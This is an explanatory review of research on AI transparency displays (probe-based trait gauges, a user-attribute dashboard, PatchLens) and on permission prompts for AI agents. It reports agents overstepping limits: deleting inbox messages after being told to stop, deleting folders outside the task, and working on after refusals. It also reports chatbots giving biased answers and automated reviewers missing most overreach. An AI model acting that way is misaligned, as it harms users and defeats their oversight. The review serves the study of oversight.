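In the example, the first number separates the two groups perfectly, while the second varies widely within each group. A probe might therefore learn weights of 2 and 0 and a constant of −6. Difference in means gave the activations (3, 1) and (1, 5) the same score. With this probe, (3, 1) has a total of 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability of sycophancy, and (1, 5) has a total of −4, which corresponds to about 2%.

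In *Neural Transparency*, an earlier study by the same team, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) preferred difference in means to probes because it needs less data and no training, but they acknowledged that probes might capture traits more faithfully.

Both methods can detect information in the activations that has no effect on the reply. Researchers test for this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and checking whether its replies change.

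### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses about its user

This line of displays began with TalkTuner, which shows users what can be inferred about them from a chatbot's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. To get conversations in which the user's attribute was known, they had language models generate 13,900 by role-playing people with a given attribute.

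The probes were right 94–98% of the time on invented conversations that were not used to train them. The team also steered the model along the probes' directions and asked GPT-4 which of two answers suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 80–93% of questions, so the directions influenced replies. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot replied that no direct flights to Hawaii were available, although it had offered them before.

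Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and a version of the dashboard that let them change the readings for the third. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below their accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

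These figures are available because users know their own age, gender and education. They can therefore spot a wrong reading at once, which they could not do with a gauge for sycophancy. But a reading that is wrong about the user can still correctly indicate how the chatbot is treating them. One man saw that the dashboard showed his gender as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. Chen and colleagues observed several such matches.

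Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. When one participant set his status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male trusted the chatbot less as a result. Others trusted it more when its guesses about them were correct, and five said that seeing the guesses was uncomfortable. Participants discovered many of the biases by changing a guess on the dashboard and comparing the answers, so the display alone might have revealed much less. The study did not measure whether the dashboard helped people predict the chatbot's answers or make better decisions.

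### Predicted traits while designing a chatbot

The display in *Neural Transparency* describes the chatbot instead of the user. Eighty people in the United States each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. They could revise the prompt at any time. Forty-two of them saw a circular chart of how strongly their prompt activated traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

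Before the chart appeared, every participant predicted the traits that their prompt would produce. The predictions differed significantly from the chart's scores for 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. But nobody made a second set of predictions with the chart in view, so the study can't show whether the chart improved them. The study also compared the predictions with the chart's scores rather than the chatbot's replies, so some of the apparent misjudgement could be error in the scores. Karny and colleagues note that converting people's ratings to the same scale as the scores may have exaggerated it.

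| | Definitions only | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the prompt written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Reached the desired character, from 1 to 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was significant (p = 0.042). People who saw the chart did not revise their prompts more, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

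The paper concludes that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase in trust during the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group with the chart started out slightly more trusting. If the effect is real, it is bad for safety, because people trusted the chatbot more without changing anything about it. One explanation Karny and colleagues offer is that the task was too easy. None of the 80 prompts activated the toxicity gauge, so participants had little reason to make changes.

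### A gauge that moves during a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can drift over a long conversation, which a chart based only on the system prompt cannot show. In the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues recalculated the scores for six traits after every message. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a chatbot that would role-play any character. Nobody had a display in the first conversation. In the second, 81 saw only definitions of the traits, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated during the conversation, with a graph of each trait over time and a message naming the trait that had just changed most.

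Participants rated the six traits from −10 to 10 before and after each conversation. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the scores:

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits).

In the first conversation, the average error was between 0.57 and 0.71, or about six or seven points on the original scale.

People with either display had lower errors in the second conversation. When their ratings after the conversation were compared with the chatbot's average scores, the improvement was 0.36 standard deviations. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. The standard deviation of errors in the first conversation seems to have been about 0.17, so an improvement of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 0.06, or just over half a point on the rating scale. The paper also gives an average error of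 0.33 for people with a display, which is hard to reconcile with such a small effect.

The larger problem is that the researchers measured the error in people's ratings against the same scores that the changing chart displayed. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy an answer, because they had to judge a whole conversation. But the answer was an average of the displayed scores, so participants could still estimate it from the chart. The study shows that people can read the chart and adjust their ratings towards its scores. To show that people understood the chatbot better, the researchers would have needed independent ratings of its behaviour, for example from people who read the conversations without seeing any scores.

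People who saw no display gave ratings that were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading the replies did not help people form an accurate picture of the model. But people should know more about the chatbot's behaviour after reading its replies, so it is also possible that the scores describe that behaviour poorly.

One participant, who asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although the gauge had been on the unempathetic side at every turn, averaging −0.38. The paper treats the participant as mistaken, but the replies did read as supportive, and if the gauge's zero was off-centre, it could show a kind chatbot as unempathetic. Another participant saw only the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot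 "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The updated score, which this participant never saw, had dropped to about −0.5, consistent with that impression.

In the study, people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot (a rise of 0.41 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (0.27). People with a display showed no such increase in confidence. This suggests the display limited overconfidence, but the paper reports no direct test of the difference between the groups. The study also did not measure whether anyone acted differently, for instance by rejecting flattery or ending a conversation.

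### Letting people test the model themselves

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internal state. The tool uses a technique called the logit lens to show which words the model's state most resembles at each layer, and it has no trait gauges. Users can drag a state from one sentence into another, which researchers call activation patching, and see whether the model's prediction changes. In the main example, dragging a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

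The researchers randomly assigned people without a background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. They analysed results from 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users. On a 13-question test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 right answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens might teach noticeably less or about the same, but it is unlikely to teach much more.

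The tools differed more in what people did with them. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Many adapted the tutorial's examples. One person told the model "My favorite color is Purple" and then asked for the colour. This shows that non-experts will run their own experiments on a model, but the tools' designs explain some of the gap. The PatchLens tutorial suggested in each unit that learners try their own prompt, while Transformer Explainer opened with a sentence that people could explore without typing anything.

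The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, although the PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly. One of that group's lowest scores was on the difference between a model being confident and being correct. Its members also overestimated how well they understood this difference, which is worrying for anyone who has to act on a chatbot's answers.

Patching lets users test a reading, which a trait gauge does not. If the display suggests that the model is representing Paris, a user can copy that state into another sentence and see whether the model's prediction changes. The result applies only to one layer, one position and one pair of sentences, and Lincroft and colleagues point out that nothing in the output shows this limit. In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, several declined to judge the techniques or said they trusted the logit lens because of the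 people running the session.

### What does a gauge labelled "honesty" measure?

The designer of a percentage gauge chooses what the label means, where the scale starts and ends, and which layer of the model to read. As with attention highlights, users can't see these choices on the screen, so they may read the gauge as they would a thermometer.

The label is the most misleading part. In both of their studies, Karny and colleagues call the opposite of sycophancy "honest". *Steering at the Source* (2026), another paper on trait directions, defines sycophancy as pleasing the user through praise and agreement, and the opposite of that is closer to bluntness. If the chatbot bluntly told the nurse that a dangerous drug combination was safe, the gauge could correctly register an absence of flattery and display "80% honest" beside the wrong answer. She would probably take this as a reason to believe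 the answer.

The 2025 chart also labelled the opposite of hallucination "truthful". *Steering at the Source* defines hallucination as trying to fabricate details to seem knowledgeable. Researchers find a direction for this trait by telling a model to make things up, so the direction may not register an ordinary wrong answer about two drugs, which the model gives without any such instruction.

The percentages can mislead too. On a trait gauge, 35% means 35% of the highest score in the designers' simulations, while on the 2024 dashboard it is the probability given by the probe. Neither figure is the share of statements that are honest. Percentages may also not be comparable between traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits in conflict with a model's safety training, such as self-interest, stay weak even under strong steering. If the simulations never made the model very toxic, "100% toxic"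 could describe much milder behaviour than "100% empathetic" does.

Each team checked its readings before using them.

| Display | What the team compared readings with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, user attributes | Labels of invented conversations | 94–98% right |
| Chen and colleagues, user attributes | What users said about themselves | 78% right after six turns |
| Karny and colleagues, chatbot design | Trait level requested in a system prompt | R² from 0.34 to 0.90 |
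| Karny and colleagues, conversation | Trait level requested in a system prompt | R² of at least 0.90 |
| Karny and colleagues, conversation | Messages meant to push a trait up or down | Shifts from 0.01 to 0.69 |

R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for. In the 2025 study, it was lowest for hallucination (0.34) and at most 0.57 for sycophancy, two of the three traits that the researchers had chosen for safety. The chart displayed these traits just like empathy and formality, which had much better results. The researchers also noticed that shorter prompts gave more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same, so a user could have changed the displayed scores just by shortening a prompt.

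The 2026 scores fit much better, but the test was easy. A language model wrote prompts asking for, say, empathy at level 3 out of 10, and the researchers checked whether the scores rose with the requested level. Three people, including one of the authors, also rated 60 of the prompts and were about one point away from the requested level on average, which confirms that the prompts asked for the intended levels. Neither check involved rating the chatbot's replies. The scores may partly reflect the instruction the model had just read, and there is no such instruction to detect when a chatbot drifts towards sycophancy in a real conversation. R² would also stay the same if every score were too high by a fixed amount, so it can't show whether the zero point is in the right place.

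Messages written to make the chatbot sycophantic raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 for the assistant and 0.14 for the role-playing chatbot, whereas messages written to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 and 0.69. Either the messages had little effect on the chatbot's sycophancy or the gauge failed to register it, and there is no way to tell which without ratings of the replies. Either way, the display draws users' attention to whichever trait has just changed most, so it would usually highlight a larger change in another trait instead of a small rise in sycophancy.

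A better check would compare the gauge with what the model does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this by recording, for each response, the projection onto the trait's direction, the model's choice in a game (such as how much money it shares), and another model's rating of the text. For sycophancy, researchers could add a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions that the model normally answers correctly, and record when its answer changes to match the opinion.

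The gauge would fail this test if it read high as often when the model held firm as when it gave in, like a warning cue unrelated to errors. The readings would also be wrong if rewording a message changed them but not the model's answer, as happened with the shorter prompts.

Users could not run these checks on most commercial chatbots because the checks require access to the model's activations. They would depend on the company selling the chatbot to build the gauge and report its readings accurately. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could quietly lower the displayed sycophancy to make its product look safer. The nurse can check an answer about two drugs in the prescribing information, but she has no similar source for checking the gauge.

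## Can users judge the risk when an AI agent asks for permission?

The nurse who reads a wrong answer can still phone the pharmacist before acting on it. She has less time with an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, change files, send messages or spend money. If an agent deletes a folder, checking afterwards may be too late. Many agents therefore pause before certain actions and show a permission prompt, where the user must approve or refuse the action.

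A permission prompt is stronger than an instruction typed into the conversation because the software around the model enforces the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

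### What a permission prompt shows

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which programmers use to write and test software. They do much of their work through shell commands, lines of text that tell a computer which program to run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before every shell command and file change. The user typically sees the command and can allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse.

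Suppose the nurse asks an agent on her laptop to turn a folder of shift rotas into a calendar. The agent downloads a free converter and asks to run this command:

`python3 setup.py`

The command runs whatever program is in the file setup.py. Many software packages use a file of that name for installation, so the request looks routine. But the file could install the converter, delete the rotas or send the nurse's saved passwords to a stranger, and the prompt would look the same in each case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this command as an example of a prompt that hides what the user is authorising. A programmer could read the file, though few would do so for every prompt, and the nurse probably wouldn't understand it.

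Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. One option was to approve the command and not be asked again about `sed -i`, the part that edits a file. A user who chose this option just to make the one-word change would also have approved later edits of the same form.

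Rules based on the text of a command have a similar weakness. Even if a user blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can delete the same files through a Python program.

### The python3 setup.py prompt, rewritten

The nurse needs to know what will change, how far the change reaches, whether she can undo it and whether she asked for it. If the invented script deletes the rotas after installing the converter, a better prompt might look like this:

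| | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Run `python3 setup.py` | Install a calendar converter and delete 212 files |
| Scope | Not shown | The whole "Rotas" folder, including last year's |
| Reversibility | Not shown | You can uninstall the converter. You cannot recover the files, because there is no backup |
| Your request | Not shown | "Turn my rotas into a calendar" |

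She could refuse this without knowing any Python. The last line uses her own words because the model that chose the action may also misjudge whether it fits what she asked for.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Based on the results, they recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so a prompt about access alone would not have revealed the problem.

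It is hard to know what a command will do before it runs. A second model could summarise the script that the command runs, but the summary could be fluent and wrong, and the script might download more code once it starts. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which runs the command but keeps its changes separate from the user's real files. The user then sees which files the command added, changed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. This list comes from the file system, so it doesn't depend on a model's account of what happened.

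In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but YoloFS still held them back for the user to reject. A tired user might still miss them in a long list.

Holding changes back works only when they can be delayed. An email or password can't be taken back once a program has sent it. YoloFS therefore requires the user's permission before a program reads a sensitive file, and shows the file's location instead of the command. The location is more informative for a programmer, but the nurse might not know that a file called `id_rsa` can give access to other computers, so she would still need a plain explanation of what could happen if she allowed it.

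### What the reports of file damage can show

Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They found 205 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. The researchers defined categories of cause by analysing 100 reports themselves, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

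Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so six involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software meant to restrain it contributed to 218. Some reports had more than one of these causes.

In most of the 80 cases, approval was automatic, so users had no prompt to misjudge. Better wording would have helped them only if it had kept them from turning prompts off. Zhong and colleagues think it might have, because they believe people approve everything when prompts are frequent and uninformative. This is plausible, but the reports aren't enough to confirm it.

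The reports also can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. For the same reason, they don't show that automatic approval is riskier. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a figure of over 40% for people who have reached 750 sessions. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the file-damage reports, which falls between those two figures, as one would expect if it made no difference. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. People are also much more likely to post about a lost folder than about a bad command they refused, so the reports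 mostly leave out cases where a permission prompt prevented damage.

### How often people refuse

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't by themselves show that users are careless, because Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99% of them.

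According to the website Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 commands that researchers knew to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, a model that assesses each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

Researchers call this decline approval fatigue: people stop examining prompts after approving many harmless ones. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise. The result comes from a company with a product to promote, and the two catch rates don't count false alarms on safe commands.

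Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than this. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Some may overestimate how careful they are, but careful reading can also fail to reveal the risk, because a command like `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

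Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and concludes that developers read plans but click through individual commands. Rejecting a plan may be a way of editing it, so the rejection rates for plans and commands aren't directly comparable. Still, a plan, like the rewritten prompt, describes the work in terms closer to the user's request.

### Approving each action, automated review or rules set in advance

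In an August 2026 experiment, Yan compared three ways of controlling an AI agent. The 113 participants were in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and personal errands. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

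One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, with details such as the recipient or the amount.

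| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who approved each action could tell required actions from overreach fairly well. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach, a gap of 54 points. The best displays in the engineering-exam experiment produced gaps of about 21 points, though judging a physics answer is a harder task. Completion of required actions was also high with automated review, at 96.9%, and with user-written rules.

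The rules gave less protection mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they then saw. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". The assigned tasks never required private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with the tasks, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rules.

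It is less clear why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Some of the more cautious people had chosen "never", which left less cautious people to answer the remaining prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because 60.4% of all overreach in this group went ahead, even counting what "never" blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

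After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between rules and approving each action in how much overreach was blocked remained statistically reliable. Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation, but excluding them gave a similar result. Rules didn't reliably save time in one simulated day, but they might over several weeks, since people set them only once.

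The automated reviewer in this experiment passed all seven overreach actions to the user, so people decided whether to allow each one. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were for overreach, and they still approved nearly half of those seven. They saw fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action and spent more time on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but they did not refuse more overreach.

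### What an automated reviewer can miss

Automated reviewers in real products also let some actions through without asking. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 sessions of developers using a coding agent and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously approved. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped six of them, or 2.1%. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another project. The reviewer approved the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files.

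This doesn't necessarily contradict the 89% in Anthropic's test, because that test used dangerous commands, while Li and colleagues counted departures from the user's earlier consent, many of which may have been harmless. Their comparison also favoured their own system, ConLeash, which detected 95.5% of the departures, because they used the same definition of a departure as ConLeash. The comparison still shows that a reviewer can be good at spotting commands that would be dangerous for anyone but miss an action that only a particular user would object to.

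Users may not know that an automated reviewer has made a decision. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The products tended to offer either frequent prompts or automated review with little user control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with a permission set to "Needs approval". The researchers found no setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop tasks, to withdraw an agent's access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. They could observe the products only from outside, and companies change them often.

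Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little effort for users, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Being able to do so matters if people allow something permanently just to dismiss a prompt.

### Options between "once" and "always"

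ConLeash is designed to narrow lasting permissions. If an agent asks to search for pricing data, the user might be able to allow searches of only the current file or of the whole sales folder. The agent can then search the chosen area without asking again, but it must ask before searching outside it.

Li and colleagues tested this with 16 people, each of whom did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual prompt, which offers "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompt. Because of these permissions, 41.9% of the agent's actions went ahead without interrupting anyone. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

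The researchers conclude that lasting permissions improved security because each had a limit. The published comparison covers people's choices and preferences, but not how many harmful requests they refused. Four of the six tasks included a request that exceeded an earlier permission, so refusals would have been the natural measure. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. People with those habits might choose the widest permission offered, then approve the next request that exceeds it.

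Permission prompts could also let users choose how broad a refusal is. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If the nurse refuses to let a script delete her rotas, she presumably doesn't want the agent to delete them another way either. A prompt could let her choose between "not with this command" and "do not delete these files at all", provided the software can enforce the broader refusal.

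### Better prompts or fewer prompts?

In Anthropic's test, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts could help because people pay less attention as they approve more of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents Anthropic's automated reviewer as a response to this approval fatigue, since the alternatives are a restricted environment that takes work to maintain or no checks at all. But if fewer prompts only keep people as alert as they were at the start, they will still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

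People in the simulated-day experiment blocked about 60% of overreach when they read a plain description of each action. That figure isn't directly comparable, because seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than in ordinary use, and the actions were everyday ones. Plain wording may explain part of the difference, but it clearly isn't enough. A third of the people who approved actions one at a time let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

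The two approaches work best together. Software can hold back reversible changes and list them at the end, which removes many prompts without giving the agent the final decision. The remaining prompts would concern irreversible actions, and for those it is worth writing out the effect, the scope and the user's request. None of these experiments measured how changing only a prompt's wording affects the number of harmful actions people refuse, so the benefit of the rewritten version is still a guess.

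Some indirect evidence supports showing users whether a task needs the action an agent asks to take. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States which personal data an agent could share to complete various tasks. Some requests included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed the task required it, but only about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. Every request carried a general warning that the agent might ask for too much, which evidently didn't prevent the oversharing. Participants judged for themselves whether the data was necessary, so the study did not test whether telling them it was unnecessary would make them refuse.

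There is little evidence about people who don't program. The file-damage reports, the published approval rates and the practitioner survey come mainly from software development, and Li and colleagues recruited people who already used AI agents. The experiments by Yan and by Wu and colleagues included a wider public, but they used simulations in which participants couldn't lose money or files. Neither experiment showed people raw commands, so nobody has measured how much worse the nurse would do with `python3 setup.py` than with the rewritten prompt.

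The evidence here also doesn't cover practitioners approving an agent's actions in their own field. If an agent prepared an order for ibuprofen and asked the nurse to approve it, she would understand its effect far better than she understands a shell command's. But she might also see dozens of such orders in a shift, nearly all correct, before one came up for a patient with an ulcer.

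## How should an explanation display be tested before people depend on it?

Suppose a hospital wants to show its nurses a list beside each chatbot answer about a drug, naming any conditions in the patient's record that the chatbot's reasoning never mentioned. Other displays that also seemed sensible have persuaded people without informing them. The product team can run an experiment before launch to find out what the list does, and published studies show most of the ways such an experiment can go wrong.

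### A test in seven steps

1. Name the action that the display should prompt. Here, it is phoning the pharmacist before giving the drug. In the study of a personality gauge that moved during a conversation, participants only rated the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the gauge changed what anyone did.
2. Recruit the people who will use the display, and give them the same instructions that ordinary users will get. In the British workshops on heart-attack predictions, Alattal and colleagues found that clinicians struggled with charts that the data scientists considered simple.
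3. Prepare right answers, wrong answers and answers whose reasoning omits something important. Readers of moral reasoning missed planted omissions more often than other planted errors, so a test without omissions would make readers look more careful than they are.
4. Show the same answers to a second, randomly chosen group without the display. The pilot study by Alattal and colleagues had no such group, so it can't show what the explanations added.
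5. Record each decision before asking for any opinion. The clinicians who preferred written rationales to attention highlights never had to reject a wrong prediction, so their preference doesn't show which display would have helped them do it.
6. Report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. In the same pilot study, the clinicians' accuracy improved overall, and that figure alone would hide the one wrong diagnosis they adopted from the model.
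7. Repeat the test after several weeks of use. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

The British pilot study also shows why the sixth step matters for safety. The model had misclassified only two of the study's ten patients, one in each direction. The clinicians' wrong switch appears to have involved the patient whom the model called low-risk but who was at high risk of a heart attack. The other four switches corrected false alarms, but they may not make up for one missed high-risk patient, and a hospital can weigh the two only if it sees both numbers.

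### Preparing the questions

For each question, the test could let the nurse give the drug, withhold it or phone the pharmacist. The team would treat an answer as accepted when she follows it without phoning. It would also count her calls about right answers, since each one takes up time.

The team can write each question in two versions. In both, the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a patient with knee pain. The patient can safely take it in the first version, but in the second the record also mentions an active stomach ulcer, so the recommendation is wrong. Each nurse sees only one version, chosen at random. This makes the questions with right answers comparable to those with wrong ones, unlike in the experiment with the fictional system Theta.

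The test should use the list that the real software produces, including its mistakes. The FDA describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on automation: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software did not prompt them. The second kind could occur if the software reads only the diagnoses listed in the record and the ulcer appears only in a physician's note. The nurse would then see an empty list beside a dangerous answer. Some test questions should create this situation, because an empty list may reassure her more than no list would, and the team can't find that out from questions on which the list works.

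Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring which parts of an answer people adopt when the answer is only partly right. In the hospital's test, the team could record the drug and the dose as separate decisions and score each as right or wrong.

The test questions need to be varied enough that the result applies to other questions. Palod and colleagues gave all their participants the same four exam problems and drew another four for each person at random from a larger set. The fixed problems make it easier to compare displays, because every group faces the same difficulty. The random ones make it less likely that the result depends on a few unusual problems. Results can depend on the kind of question, as deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about news headlines but had no measurable effect on their beliefs about trivia.

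Nurses should also have about as much time in the test as they would on the ward, because a nurse who might check every item on the list in a quiet hour might check none at the end of a shift.

### How many judgements does the test need?

The number depends on the smallest improvement that the team wants to be able to detect. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about 54% of wrong answers without an explanation and 47% with a two-sided one. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall of the same size. By convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. It also aims for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is approximately

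n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.54 and 0.47, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2484 + 0.2491) ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 796,

or about 800 judgements with each display. Right answers don't count towards this total. If half the answers in the test are right, the team needs about 1,600 judgements per display.

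The number of judgements a study needs depends on the square of the difference between the rates, so small effects take many more judgements to detect. A fall from 54% to 40%, twice as large as one from 54% to 47%, would need only about 195 judgements of wrong answers per group. Palod and colleagues had about 100. A study of that size has at most a 17% chance of detecting the smaller fall, and reaches an 80% chance only for a fall of about 20 points.

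The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different nurse. In practice each nurse would answer several questions, and a trusting nurse will tend to accept most of the wrong answers she sees. Ten judgements from her therefore provide less information than one judgement from each of ten nurses. The usual correction is

judgements needed = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

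where *m* is the number of wrong answers each nurse judges and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar one nurse's judgements are to each other. It is 0 if knowing one of her decisions tells you nothing about the next, and 1 if she always decides the same way. When about half of wrong answers are accepted overall, a *ρ* of 0.1 means that nurses' own acceptance rates typically differ from the average by about 16 points. A *ρ* of 0.3 means about 27 points.

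If each nurse judges four wrong answers and *ρ* is 0.1, the team needs 796 × 1.3 ≈ 1,035 judgements in each group, from 259 nurses. The table gives the number of nurses for other cases.

| Wrong answers per nurse | Nurses per group, ρ = 0.1 | Nurses per group, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 796 | 796 |
| 4 | 259 | 379 |
| 10 | 152 | 295 |
| 20 | 116 | 267 |

Each additional question per nurse helps less than the one before. The team needs at least 796 × *ρ* nurses per group no matter how many questions each nurse answers, which is about 80 in one column and 239 in the other. The two values of *ρ* are only illustrations, and the team could get its own rough estimate from a small pilot study.

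Judgements of the same question also resemble each other, because some wrong answers fool nearly everyone. The correction above does not account for this, so the team should use many different questions and analyse the results with a statistical model that allows for differences between questions as well as between nurses.

Few hospitals could spare 500 nurses for a test. One alternative is to have each nurse answer some questions with the list and others without it, so that differences between nurses affect the result less. But a nurse who has just seen "Stomach ulcer: not considered" may think of ulcers on the next question even without the list, and the test would then understate how much the list helps. Several hospitals could also run the test together, or one hospital could run a smaller test and accept that it will detect only large effects.

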